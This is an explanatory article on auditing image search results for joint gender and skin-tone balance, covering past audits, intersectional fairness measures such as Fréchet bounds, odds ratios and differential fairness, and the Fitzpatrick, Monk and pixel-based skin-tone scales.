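# Measuring Gender and Skin-Tone Balance Jointly in Image Search Results

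## Image search and the people it shows

Image search finds the pictures in a large collection that best match a query. When the query concerns people ("nurse", "CEO", "team meeting"), the results also show some mix of genders and skin tones, which researchers have measured for more than a decade. Most have counted women and men. Fewer have counted lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, and fewer still have recorded both attributes together, which is necessary to learn how often a subgroup such as darker-skinned women appears. Balance on gender alone or skin tone alone is called single-attribute balance, and balance across all the subgroups together is called joint balance.

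These counts are based on appearance because labelers have only the photograph to go on. "Gender" in this field therefore usually means presented gender, the gender a viewer perceives in the image, which may differ from the person's gender identity.

### From a query to a page of pictures

Many current retrieval systems work with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for an image or a piece of text, in such a way that similar items get similar lists. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, does this for words and pictures alike, so that the phrase "a firefighter" and a photograph of a firefighter land close together. The system computes an embedding for every image in its candidate pool (everything it could show) ahead of time. When a query arrives, it embeds the query too and scores each image by cosine similarity:

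$$\cos(q, x) = \frac{q \cdot x}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

Here *q* is the query's embedding and *x* is the image's. The score depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system sorts the images by score and shows the first *k*, known as the top-k results. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024) describe retrieval this way, with "Fortune 500 CEOs" as the sample query.

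The search engine ranks each image by its own score, and no step considers the page as a whole or the mix of people on it. A modest difference in scores between groups can then produce a lopsided page, because the top k images come from the extreme end of the ranking. For example, a hypothetical pool contains pictures of 500 men and 500 women, all equally good pictures of a CEO. Each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, but the men's curve is half a standard deviation higher. The top 50 will hold about 37 men and 13 women.

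Real pools are rarely that even, but for gender, a shortage of images does not seem to be the main problem. Guilbeault, who led a large study of gender in online images, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that men outnumber women online, but that ample images of both exist for every occupation in the study. The remark is about women in general and does not address how many images exist of darker-skinned women in a given occupation.

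Commercial engines also rely on text. Celis and Keswani (2019) note in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* that Google uses information from the web page around an image to attach keywords to it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Some Image Search Results Look Racist* reports an example from Danny Sullivan of Google. A search for white couples had returned many interracial ones because, he explained, people who post a picture of a white couple tend to write just "couple" and mention "white" only when the partners differ in race. This kind of skew starts with what people leave out of their captions, before any model compares anything. Outside auditors can seldom tell such causes apart, so they measure the output instead.

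Dash (2023) points out in *Fairness in Image Search* that image results fill a grid, so a user sees many at once without clicking through. Users can therefore see the composition of the first few rows at a glance, which they can't do with a page of ten text links.

### Who appears, and how well the system works for them

Researchers use the term representational harm for cases where a system reinforces a group's marginal position by stereotyping it or leaving it out. In a well-known case from 2016, a Google image search for "three black teenagers" brought up mugshots, while "three white kids" brought up mostly happy children. Google replied that its results reflect what is on the web and how people describe it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) grants that the fault may lie with society but notes that the pictures could still influence people's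 beliefs.

Joint balance concerns representation, meaning who appears in the results, which is separate from how accurately a system treats each group. A results page with no darker-skinned women on it has a representation problem even if all the software involved is flawless. Accuracy problems, such as a face-analysis tool that keeps mistaking darker-skinned women for men, still matter in practice because an auditor who uses software to label the faces will carry its errors into the count.

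Judging balance also requires a standard to compare the counts with. That standard can be equal representation, where each group has roughly the same number of results, or proportional representation, where each group's share of the results matches its share in a reference distribution, such as the people who do the job. People disagree about which standard a search engine should aim for, and the same page can meet one but not the other.

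### Counting women and men

Most later work builds on *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015). In July 2013 the researchers downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations, and three crowd workers labelled every image for the presence of women and men. Some occupations were unusable. "Dishwasher" returned mostly machines, and many of the firefighters were dark silhouettes whose gender the workers could not agree on. The researchers compared the results for the remaining 45 occupations with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

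The gender balance in the images matched the workforce fairly well, but women were slightly underrepresented. In an occupation where women hold half the jobs, about 45% of the images would show women (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). The images also slightly exaggerated gender stereotypes, though the evidence for this is weaker, because a model that included the stereotype effect fitted the data only somewhat better than one without it (p = 0.06). The two distortions add up in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel in female-dominated ones.

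People usually quote this study for its figure on chief executives. Celis and Keswani report that women made up 10% of the top 100 images and 28% of US CEOs, and Oesterling and colleagues repeat those numbers. The University of Washington (2015), where two of the researchers worked, announced 11% and 27%, a difference that hardly matters. CEO was one of the extreme cases, which the quotation tends to hide. For nearly half of the occupations, the share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the actual share.

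Kay and colleagues also tested whether the gender mix of image results affects viewers. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, came back two weeks later, saw a set of results with a manipulated gender mix, and estimated again. On average, the pictures accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. That is a small effect from a single exposure, and the study did not follow anyone for longer. A separate set of ratings showed that a page can have the right number of women and still portray them badly. Raters judged people whose gender went against the stereotype of the job to look less professional, and many of the female construction workers were models in costume.

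In a follow-up study, the Pew Research Center (2018) used machine vision instead of crowd workers and again compared the results with the US workforce. Celis and Keswani recount that, for many occupations, Pew found images of women ranked lower than images of men, a difference that a count of the whole page would miss.

The 2015 study did not measure skin tone. The researchers checked that their 45 occupations had shares of Asian, Black and Hispanic workers similar to those in the government's full list of 535. But the crowd workers recorded only gender, so their labels could not show how many of the women were darker-skinned. To find out, Celis and Keswani had to collect new Google images for the same 96 occupations in 2019.

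### Why race and sex need examining together

The case for examining gender and skin tone together comes from legal scholarship and predates image search. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) argued that US courts considered race and sex discrimination separately, and so could miss harm to Black women.

Her leading case is *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession, it laid people off by seniority, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. Five of them sued, arguing that the seniority system carried the earlier discrimination forward. The court refused to hear a claim on behalf of Black women as such, holding that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim because General Motors had been hiring women for years, although those women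 were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join a different race case against the same employer, which would have defeated the point of suing as Black women.

In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, a second case in the article, the plaintiff had statistics showing a significant gap in promotions between men and women and a smaller one between Black and white men. The court did not let her represent all women or all Black workers, so she had to argue from the tiny figures for Black women alone. Promoting two Black women would have brought the company to the expected number, and the court declined to infer discrimination from such a small shortfall. Search audits also have to work with small numbers, since two pictures are 4% of a top 50.

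Crenshaw argued that Black women's experience is more than racism and sexism added together, and that including Black women in an existing framework would not by itself fix the framework. Joint counts of search results capture only the part of her argument that can be expressed in numbers, which is that the totals for women and for Black people can both look fine while Black women are missing. The counts cannot determine how the women in the results are portrayed.

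Evaluation by subgroup reached computer vision with Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a face. They grouped faces by skin tone instead of race, on the grounds that racial categories shift between countries and that people within one category vary a good deal in skin tone. Their test set held official photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The error rates in spring 2017 were:

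| Software | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The Face++ row is the clearest example of how measuring a single attribute can hide differences between groups. Its error rate was 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, yet darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate of the four gender and skin-tone groups. Nearly all the errors among darker-skinned people were for women.

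The companies improved their tools after the study came out, so these figures are historical. They also measure accuracy, so they aren't evidence of who appears in search results. But Buolamwini and Gebru also counted who appeared in existing face collections. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, 20.4% of the people were darker-skinned and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A joint audit of image search measures figures like the second one.

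### Live search in recent audits

The audits published in 2025 and 2026 have mostly moved from occupations to politics and history, and they mostly count gender. For *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) searched Google from 56 countries in August 2023 for the name of each parliamentary chamber plus the word "person". Women made up about 29% of the people shown for lower chambers and 28% for upper ones, compared with 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide in 2024. Google's results were therefore close to proportional representation, if anything slightly above it, but far short of equal representation. Amazon's Rekognition software labelled the images, and *Gender Shades* gives some reason to question whether such software's errors fall evenly across subgroups.

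That work covers race only in its experiments. Respondents who saw results that heavily underrepresented women or nonwhite politicians then underestimated those groups' presence in politics by roughly ten percentage points. These results were more extreme than those Google was returning, so the experiments show the effect a badly skewed page could have.

Results can be skewed even when the user searches for women. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit conducted before the 2023 Swiss federal elections, found that searches for women candidates returned as many men as women. *Invisible in Search?* (2025) applied the same method to historical memory, collecting 4,381 Google images of Holocaust victims from 35 locations, partly to compare how many women and men they show.

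There is less evidence on skin tone, and it is older. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a paper on image generators, cites *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) in its review of what is known about skin tone in search. *Perceptions in Pixels* appears to be the most recent audit of live search to label both gender and skin tone. It used queries that a panel of US residents had actually typed, instead of a researcher's list of occupations, and excluded those that named a particular person or specified a gender or race. In August 2022 the team ran the queries on Google and Bing, and crowd workers labelled the faces in the top 15 results for a sample of 220 queries.

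Presented gender was nearly even on both Google and Bing, but skin tone skewed light. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), between 63% and 69% of Google's images and between 67% and 72% of Bing's fell in the three lightest tones. It is hard to say how far this departs from the population. Gleason and colleagues could compare gender with the US Census, but no equivalent exists for the Monk scale, so they compared skin tone with the scale's midpoint instead.

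One graph in the appendix shows the joint distribution of gender and skin tone. People in the two lightest tones were significantly more likely to present as feminine, so the women in the results tended to have lighter skin than the men. This imbalance appeared on pages where a count of women and men alone would have raised no concern.

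## Why separate balance on gender and skin tone leaves the joint mix open

Gleason and colleagues found that on pages with nearly equal numbers of women and men, the women tended to have lighter skin than the men. This can happen because many different mixes of the four subgroups produce the same totals for women and men and the same totals for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people.

### Fifty images

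Suppose a search returns 50 images with one person in each. There are 25 women and 25 men, and 25 of the 50 people are darker-skinned. Let *x* be the number of darker-skinned women. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Darker-skinned | Lighter-skinned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | *x* | 25 − *x* | 25 |
| Men | 25 − *x* | *x* | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Any whole number from 0 to 25 is a valid *x*, so 26 different mixes have the same balanced totals. At *x* = 0, the page shows 25 lighter-skinned women and 25 darker-skinned men. At *x* = 25, every woman is darker-skinned and every man is lighter-skinned. At *x* = 12 or 13, the four subgroups are as equal as 50 images allow. A score that uses only the totals is the same for all 26 mixes.

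In this example, darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men are always equal in number because the page is split evenly by both gender and skin tone, so one subgroup can't disappear without the other. If the page instead had 20 women and 20 darker-skinned people, it could hold 20 lighter-skinned women, 20 darker-skinned men, 10 lighter-skinned men and no darker-skinned women.

### How far the totals narrow things down

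For other totals, let *p* be the share of women on the page and *q* the share of darker-skinned people. The share of darker-skinned women, *j*, then has to satisfy

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, although George Boole had the idea in 1854. The upper limit holds because darker-skinned women cannot outnumber either women or darker-skinned people. The lower limit holds because the two groups must overlap if their shares add up to more than 100%. If a page is 70% women and 60% darker-skinned people, the shares add up to 130%, so darker-skinned women make up at least 30% of the results and at most 60%. Without more information, the range can't be any narrower, because some mix reaches each end of it (give or take a fraction of an image).

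The lower limit on the share of darker-skinned women is above zero only when *p* and *q* add up to more than 1. If women and darker-skinned people each make up 40% of the results on a page, there may be no darker-skinned women at all. So when both groups are scarce, the totals can't show that any darker-skinned women appear.

The range of possible shares for darker-skinned women is as wide as the smallest of the four single-attribute shares (women, men, darker-skinned, lighter-skinned). If a page is 90% women and 80% darker-skinned, darker-skinned women make up between 70% and 80% of it, a range of only ten percentage points. If both shares are 50%, the range is at its widest, from 0% to 50%. The separate totals therefore constrain the joint mix least when gender and skin tone are each perfectly balanced.

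### How many numbers are missing

In the 50-image table, one number was enough to complete the picture. Larger tables need more. Take a table with *a* rows and *b* columns whose totals are known, and fill it in cell by cell. The last cell in each row and each column follows by subtraction, and the others are free within limits. That leaves

$$(a-1)(b-1)$$

quantities that the totals do not fix. For two genders and two skin-tone groups this is 1. For two genders and the ten tones of the Monk scale it is 9.

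When the totals for two genders and ten skin tones are fixed, nine of the joint counts can still vary, which allows patterns that are hard to spot from the totals. Suppose 50 images show five people at each of the ten tones, and 25 of the 50 people are women. Gender and skin tone are each perfectly even, yet all the women could be in the five lightest tones and all the men in the five darkest.

When a third attribute such as age is added, a page can be balanced on every pair of attributes and still leave out some groups entirely. For example, a page of 48 images could show 12 younger darker-skinned women, 12 older lighter-skinned women, 12 older darker-skinned men and 12 younger lighter-skinned men. Every combination of gender and skin tone, of gender and age, and of skin tone and age appears equally often, but the page has no older darker-skinned women. Joint balance on the labeled attributes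 therefore doesn't guarantee balance on attributes that nobody labeled.

### Independence and the odds ratio

People who treat two balanced totals as a sign of joint balance are usually assuming independence, often without noticing. Gender and skin tone are independent on a page when darker-skinned people make up the same share of the women as of the men. In that case the joint share is simply the product of the totals:

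$$j = p \times q$$

If gender and skin tone are independent, each combination should make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the 50 images, or 12.5 people, which rounds to 12 or 13. The separate totals don't guarantee independence, so it needs to be checked against the joint counts.

The odds ratio measures how far a page departs from it. Among the women, divide the number of darker-skinned people by the number of lighter-skinned people. Do the same among the men, then divide the women's figure by the men's. In the 50-image example this comes to

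$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{x \cdot x}{(25-x)(25-x)}$$

| Darker-skinned women (*x*) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.85 |
| 13 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 25 | infinite |

An odds ratio of 1 means that gender and skin tone are independent, and a value below 1 means that darker skin is less common among the women than among the men. The odds ratio and the row and column totals together give just enough information to reconstruct the whole two-by-two table. A larger *a* × *b* table has (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) such ratios, one for each block of four neighbouring cells, and all of them equal 1 under independence.

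On a page of only 50 images, the odds ratio can vary widely by chance. If the skin-tone labels were shuffled at random, *x* would fall between 9 and 16 about 98% of the time, which corresponds to odds ratios from roughly 0.3 to 3. A single page with ten darker-skinned women is therefore weak evidence of a systematic pattern, though the same ratio across hundreds of pages would be strong evidence.

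A retrieval test by Oesterling and colleagues shows how wrong the independence assumption can be. They ran ten occupation queries on UTKFace, a collection of labelled face photographs, and took the 50 closest matches to each. On average, 32.2% of the people were women and 24% were labelled "Indian". If the two were independent, about 7.7% would have been Indian women, but only 2.8% were. The results varied a great deal between queries.

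A page of results can have an odds ratio of 1 and still show too few women or too few darker-skinned people, because the ratio measures only how the two attributes are associated. If 20% of the people are women and 10% are darker-skinned, for example, an odds ratio of 1 implies one darker-skinned woman in 50 images.

### Equal subgroups are the stronger condition

Equal shares across the four subgroups guarantee balance on gender and on skin tone separately. If each subgroup has 25% of the images, women must have 50% and so must darker-skinned people, because each total is the sum of two subgroups.

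If every subgroup is within *e* of 25%, each total is within 2*e* of 50%. For example, if *e* is four percentage points, both subgroups of women could be at 29%, which would make women 58% of the page. Balanced totals don't guarantee balanced subgroups, however. Both totals can be exactly 50% while every subgroup is off by 25 points, as happens when *x* = 0.

Small errors in the subgroups can add up to a large error in the totals, and this problem grows as the groups get finer. With two genders and ten skin tones, equal representation would give each of the 20 subgroups 5% of the images. If all ten subgroups of women are one percentage point too high, women make up 60% of the images. An auditor working with many skin tones should report the totals for each gender and skin tone alongside the subgroups.

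### Fairness gerrymandering

The same problem arises with classifiers, software that sorts people into categories such as "accept" and "reject". *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population that is half men and half women, half black and half white, with gender and race independent. A classifier accepts every black man and white woman and rejects every black woman and white man. It accepts 50% of each gender and 50% of each race, so it looks fair when either attribute is checked alone.

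They called this fairness gerrymandering and noted that it can be intentional or accidental. The people the classifier accepts have the same mix as the 50-image page at *x* = 0. Crenshaw described a similar pattern at General Motors, which hired women but for years no Black women. In the classifier example, gender and race are independent in the population, and only the selection rule links them. An evenly mixed candidate pool can therefore still produce lopsided results.

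In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens without anyone designing it, using four real datasets on crime, law school, student performance and income. They trained one set of models to equalize false positive rates (the share of actual negatives that a model wrongly labels positive) across groups defined by a single attribute, and another set to equalize them across a large family of subgroups. The single-attribute models did much worse on subgroup fairness on three of the datasets and about as well on the law school data.

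Single-attribute fairness is not always enough even when there are few protected attributes, since the income dataset had fewer than the dataset in that exception and still showed a large gap. On every dataset except the student one, reducing unfairness on single attributes also reduced it for subgroups, but by less. The experiments show that standard training methods can produce gerrymandering, but they don't show how often the ordinary two-way kind occurs, because they measured fairness on the same data that trained the models and used subgroups more elaborate than "black women".

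To measure the problem, Kearns and colleagues take each group *g*, find the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and multiply by the group's share of the population:

$$\Pr(g) \times \left| \Pr(\text{accept}) - \Pr(\text{accept} \mid g) \right| \;\le\; \gamma$$

A classifier passes if, for every group on the list, the group's gap multiplied by its share of the population is at most γ. In the example, each of the four subgroups has a gap of 0.5 and a population share of 0.25, so the product is 0.125. For women as a whole, the product is zero.

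Weighting by group size can make a large gap look small. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example with 40 people in four equal subgroups, where the classifier accepts 90% of both subgroups on one side of an attribute and 10% of both on the other. Each subgroup scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, yet the acceptance rate for each half of the population is 40 percentage points from the average. The paper presents this as subgroup fairness failing to ensure fairness on a single attribute, but it is comparing a weighted number with an unweighted one. With the same weighting, each half would score 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the subgroup figure, which is consistent with the 2*e* rule.

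### Differential fairness

The weighting also makes small groups count for less. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, objected to this because minorities are often the people who most need protection. In their example, a classifier accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its weighted gap is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the gap falls to about 0.007, even though the classifier still accepts only 10% of its members.

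Their alternative, differential fairness, compares the rates directly. For any two subgroups *s* and *t* and any outcome *y*, the ratio of the probabilities has to stay within a range set by a number ε:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(y \mid s)}{\Pr(y \mid t)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

An ε of zero means identical rates. The idea extends a US legal guideline, the 80% rule, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The formula does not include the size of a subgroup.

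Foulds and colleagues proved that if a classifier meets the condition for some ε on the full combinations of attributes, it also meets it with the same ε on any smaller set of those attributes, including each one alone. The acceptance rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for the subgroups of women, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. The averages for two groups therefore can't be further apart than the highest and lowest subgroup rates. The limit doesn't double as it does in the 50-image case, because subgroup rates are averaged, whereas shares of a page are added.

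They illustrate the result with invented university admissions data, which they adapted from a medical study:

| | Gender A admitted | Gender B admitted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 72.0% |
| Overall | 78.0% | 82.6% | |

Gender B has a higher admission rate overall but a lower one within each race, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because most applicants of gender B belong to the race with the higher admission rate. ε is 0.23 for gender alone, which is close to the 80% rule, 0.87 for race alone, and 1.51 for the four subgroups. The last value comes from rejection rates, since the university rejected 31% of applicants of gender B and race 2, about four and a half times the rate for gender A and race 1.

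Without the weights, the ratio has no finite value if a classifier never accepts anyone from a subgroup, so Foulds and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to every count. The resulting ε can depend heavily on the constant. For example, if a pool of 100 images has 25 from each subgroup and a search returns the 50 at *x* = 0, adding 1 to each count gives an ε of about 3.3, and adding 0.1 gives about 5.5. Molina and Loiseau (2022) make the same criticism about subgroups with little data in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*.

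Molina and Loiseau also worked out when single-attribute figures determine the joint one. The attributes must be independent both in the population and among the people who receive each outcome. For image search, gender and skin tone would have to be independent in the candidate pool, among the images on the page and among the images left off it. Under those conditions, the joint unfairness is at most the sum of the single-attribute figures. They write that the conditions are "almost never randomly satisfied".

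### From classification to retrieval

The arithmetic carries over to image search unchanged, and so does the lesson about the direction of inference. The fairness measures themselves carry over less well, because they compare rates. A classifier is fair in this sense if each subgroup has the same chance of acceptance. Joint balance on a results page concerns shares, meaning how much of the page each subgroup occupies. The two can point in opposite directions, as with a hypothetical pool of 1,000 images that has few darker-skinned women in it:

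| Subgroup | Images in pool | Page with equal rates | Page with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 480 | 24 | 12 |
| Darker-skinned men | 480 | 24 | 12 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 20 | 1 | 13 |

The equal-rates page includes 5% of the images in each subgroup. It scores perfectly on both classification measures but shows only one darker-skinned woman. The equal-shares page divides its 50 images as evenly as possible among the subgroups, but an image of a darker-skinned woman is 26 times as likely to appear as one of a lighter-skinned woman. If the pool had no darker-skinned women, the classification measures would leave that subgroup out because they couldn't calculate a rate for it.

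Equal rates make sense for job applicants because each has a claim to fair consideration. A photograph may not have such a claim, and the usual worry about image search is what viewers see. Oesterling and colleagues likewise call representation in retrieval "a fundamentally different problem" from the one addressed by the classifier-fairness methods that inspired their work.

Retrieval also has a fixed number of places, so adding one image means removing another. The closest theoretical work is *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022), which studies a decision-maker choosing a set number of people. Each person has a true value, but the decision-maker sees a reduced value for members of certain groups, and the reductions multiply for someone in two of those groups. A common remedy is to set separate minimums for each group, such as a minimum number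 of women and a minimum number of Black people.

Mehrotra and colleagues proved that separate minimums for each attribute cannot, in general, recover all the value that the bias destroys. In one family of cases, the best possible result is as low as 8/9 of what an unbiased decision-maker would achieve. With two attributes and a fixed number of places, three subgroup counts are free, and fixing two totals still leaves one open. Minimums for each intersection can bring the result as close to the full value as desired, and setting them requires only the sizes of the intersections. The proof assumes that true value has the same distribution in every subgroup. For image search, this would mean that pictures of each subgroup match the query equally well, which will not be true for every query.

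Rules of this kind are common in ranking. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) covers methods that set a lower and an upper limit on each group's count in the top *k* results. Some versions also set limits for every shorter list starting from the top. Such limits can apply to any group, including an intersection. But if they cover only women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people, a page that alternates lighter-skinned women with darker-skinned men is evenly split on both gender and skin tone after every second result, yet contains no darker-skinned women.

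The obvious fix is to treat each intersection as its own group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects this as a general solution for classifiers, because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes and each subgroup has too few examples. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) likewise argues that data on intersectional groups are often too scarce to verify that a system is fair. An image audit with two genders and two skin-tone groups largely avoids the first problem, the growth in subgroups, because it has only four.

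Scarce data matters less for describing one page of results than for judging a search engine. Once someone has labelled all 50 images on a page, the number of darker-skinned women is a count with no sampling error. Estimating what the engine usually returns takes many pages, and finer categories require more. With two genders and ten skin tones, 50 images average 2.5 per subgroup, so some subgroups could easily be missing from a page by chance.

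## How images are labelled for gender and skin tone

A joint count needs two labels for each person on the page, one for gender and one for skin tone, and a mistake in either puts the person in the wrong subgroup. Celis and Keswani (2019) and Gleason and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers label both from the photographs. Skin tone is harder to label because it has no natural categories and the scale most researchers have used was made for another purpose.

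### Skin tone and race

Many image collections come with race labels, but these are an imperfect substitute for skin-tone labels. In *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024) report that ethnic categories correlate only moderately with the amount of melanin in the skin, which supports Buolamwini and Gebru's choice to group faces by skin tone. In *Recommendation or Discrimination?*, Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues (2019) tested whether a clothing search favoured models with the same skin tone as the model in the query image. They pointed out that a photograph can't show which race a person identifies with, and that equal treatment by skin tone is not the same as equal treatment by race.

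Some researchers still confuse skin tone with race. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used skin-tone labels and found four that used racial terms as the categories. One paper's three skin-tone categories were "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

The mismatch affects the 2019 occupation images too. Celis and Keswani labelled skin tone in the images but compared the results with the share of Black workers in each occupation, because the government statistics record race. A South Asian or Latino worker could be counted as darker-skinned in the images but not as Black in the statistics, and the reverse could happen with a light-skinned Black worker. The comparison can show whether occupations with more Black workers also have more darker-skinned people in their images, but not how large any shortfall is.

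### Fitzpatrick's six types

The most common scale has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created it in 1975 to help doctors choose a starting dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with white skin. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, the original version was a questionnaire about how the patient's skin reacted to the sun, and it did not take skin colour into account. Types V and VI were added later, for people with brown and black skin. Types I to IV therefore depend on reactions to sunlight, while types V and VI depend on pigmentation or ethnic origin (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018, *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*).

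Even on the questionnaire, only two in three people chose the same type when researchers repeated it after a few months. A crowd worker looking at a photograph has less information, because a picture doesn't show how someone tans, and the scale has no official set of colours to match against. In practice, workers judge how light or dark the person looks and record that as a type number. The scale is also coarse at the darker end, where type VI alone covers a wide range of pigmentation. Despite these problems, Monk and Eyee (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, describe it as the industry standard.

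### The Monk scale

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects people's lives, designed a ten-point alternative. He began in 2019 and drew on fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, according to Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022). Google adopted the scale in May 2022 and used it in image search to let people filter makeup looks by skin tone. A labeller compares the person with ten reference colours and picks the closest.

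The scale's ten shades are a compromise between representing people well and keeping ratings reliable. According to Google's *A closer look at the research*, raters could hardly use a 40-point scale reliably. Google and Monk surveyed thousands of US adults, who felt better represented by the ten shades than by Fitzpatrick's six types, and about as well represented as by the beauty industry's longer scales.

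In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) found that the Monk colours for lighter skin matched real skin poorly. They measured volunteers' skin with a colorimeter, a handheld device that reads colour under its own fixed light. Their own ten-point scale, derived from 2,517 such measurements, matched more closely. When they showed people both scales on a grey background, every racial group preferred the new one. On a white background, the preference reversed for most groups, and only Black participants still preferred the new scale. Each team now has survey results that favour its own scale.

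### Measuring skin tone from pixels

Software can also calculate skin tone from the image itself. It usually starts by converting the pixels to CIELAB, a colour space with three numbers: *L\** for lightness (0 is black and 100 is white), *a\** for green to red, and *b\** for blue to yellow. The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines two of them:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180^\circ}{\pi}$$

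Lighter skin gives a larger angle. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) mentions 28° as a dividing line between Fitzpatrick types I–III and types IV–VI. By this division, skin with *L\** = 60 and *b\** = 15 counts as light because its angle is about 34°, while equally light but somewhat yellower skin, with *b\** = 20, counts as dark because its angle is about 27°.

The formula leaves out *a\** entirely. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, blame this for systematic errors. Thong and colleagues prefer two separate numbers, *L\** for tone and a hue angle that runs from red to yellow:

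$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

They draw the line between light and dark at *L\** = 60, and between red and yellow at a hue of 55°. In a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, 26% of the faces were dark by this measure, but only 6% were both dark and yellow. A light-to-dark scale can't show this difference. The choice of measure can also change who counts as dark. For example, skin with *L\** = 59 and *b\** = 15 is dark by the lightness rule but light by the ITA rule.

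These measures are continuous, and *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin tone as continuous instead of starting from fixed groups. Counting darker-skinned women still requires a cutoff between lighter and darker skin.

### Lighting, cameras and perceived race

Pixel measures can't easily distinguish skin tone from the effect of lighting, which is their main weakness. Matias and colleagues warn that strong light can make a person at Monk tone 10 look like tone 3. Image search results come from many unknown cameras, and the pictures rarely contain anything to calibrate against.

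People largely correct for differences between cameras when they rate skin tone. In a second experiment by Cook and colleagues, 1,523 volunteers rated photographs of eight people, each photographed with three cameras on the same day. One camera made faces 21.7 *L\** units darker than another, or about two and a half steps on the Monk scale, but the volunteers' Monk ratings moved by less than a third of a step.

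The same volunteers were much less neutral about race. Half of the people photographed were Black and half were White, and the researchers chose them so that some from each group had similar measured skin lightness. At equal lightness, volunteers of every race rated the Black subjects about two steps darker on the Monk scale. The average rating was below 5 for every image of a White subject and above 5 for every image of a Black subject, so splitting the scale at 5 would have sorted these people by race. This was the largest bias in the study, though eight faces are too few to estimate its size precisely.

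Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. Someone testing a medical sensor that shines light through skin needs to know the actual pigmentation. An audit of image search is usually about what viewers see, and viewers probably see faces much as the volunteers did. The bigger problem for an audit is that its "skin-tone" figures may partly measure race.

### How far labellers agree

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested the Monk scale on photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. Monk himself approved the intended label for each person. Crowd workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then labelled the images, five per country for each image. The median of the 25 answers was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people, and the average distance was 0.78 of a step in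 both good and poor light.

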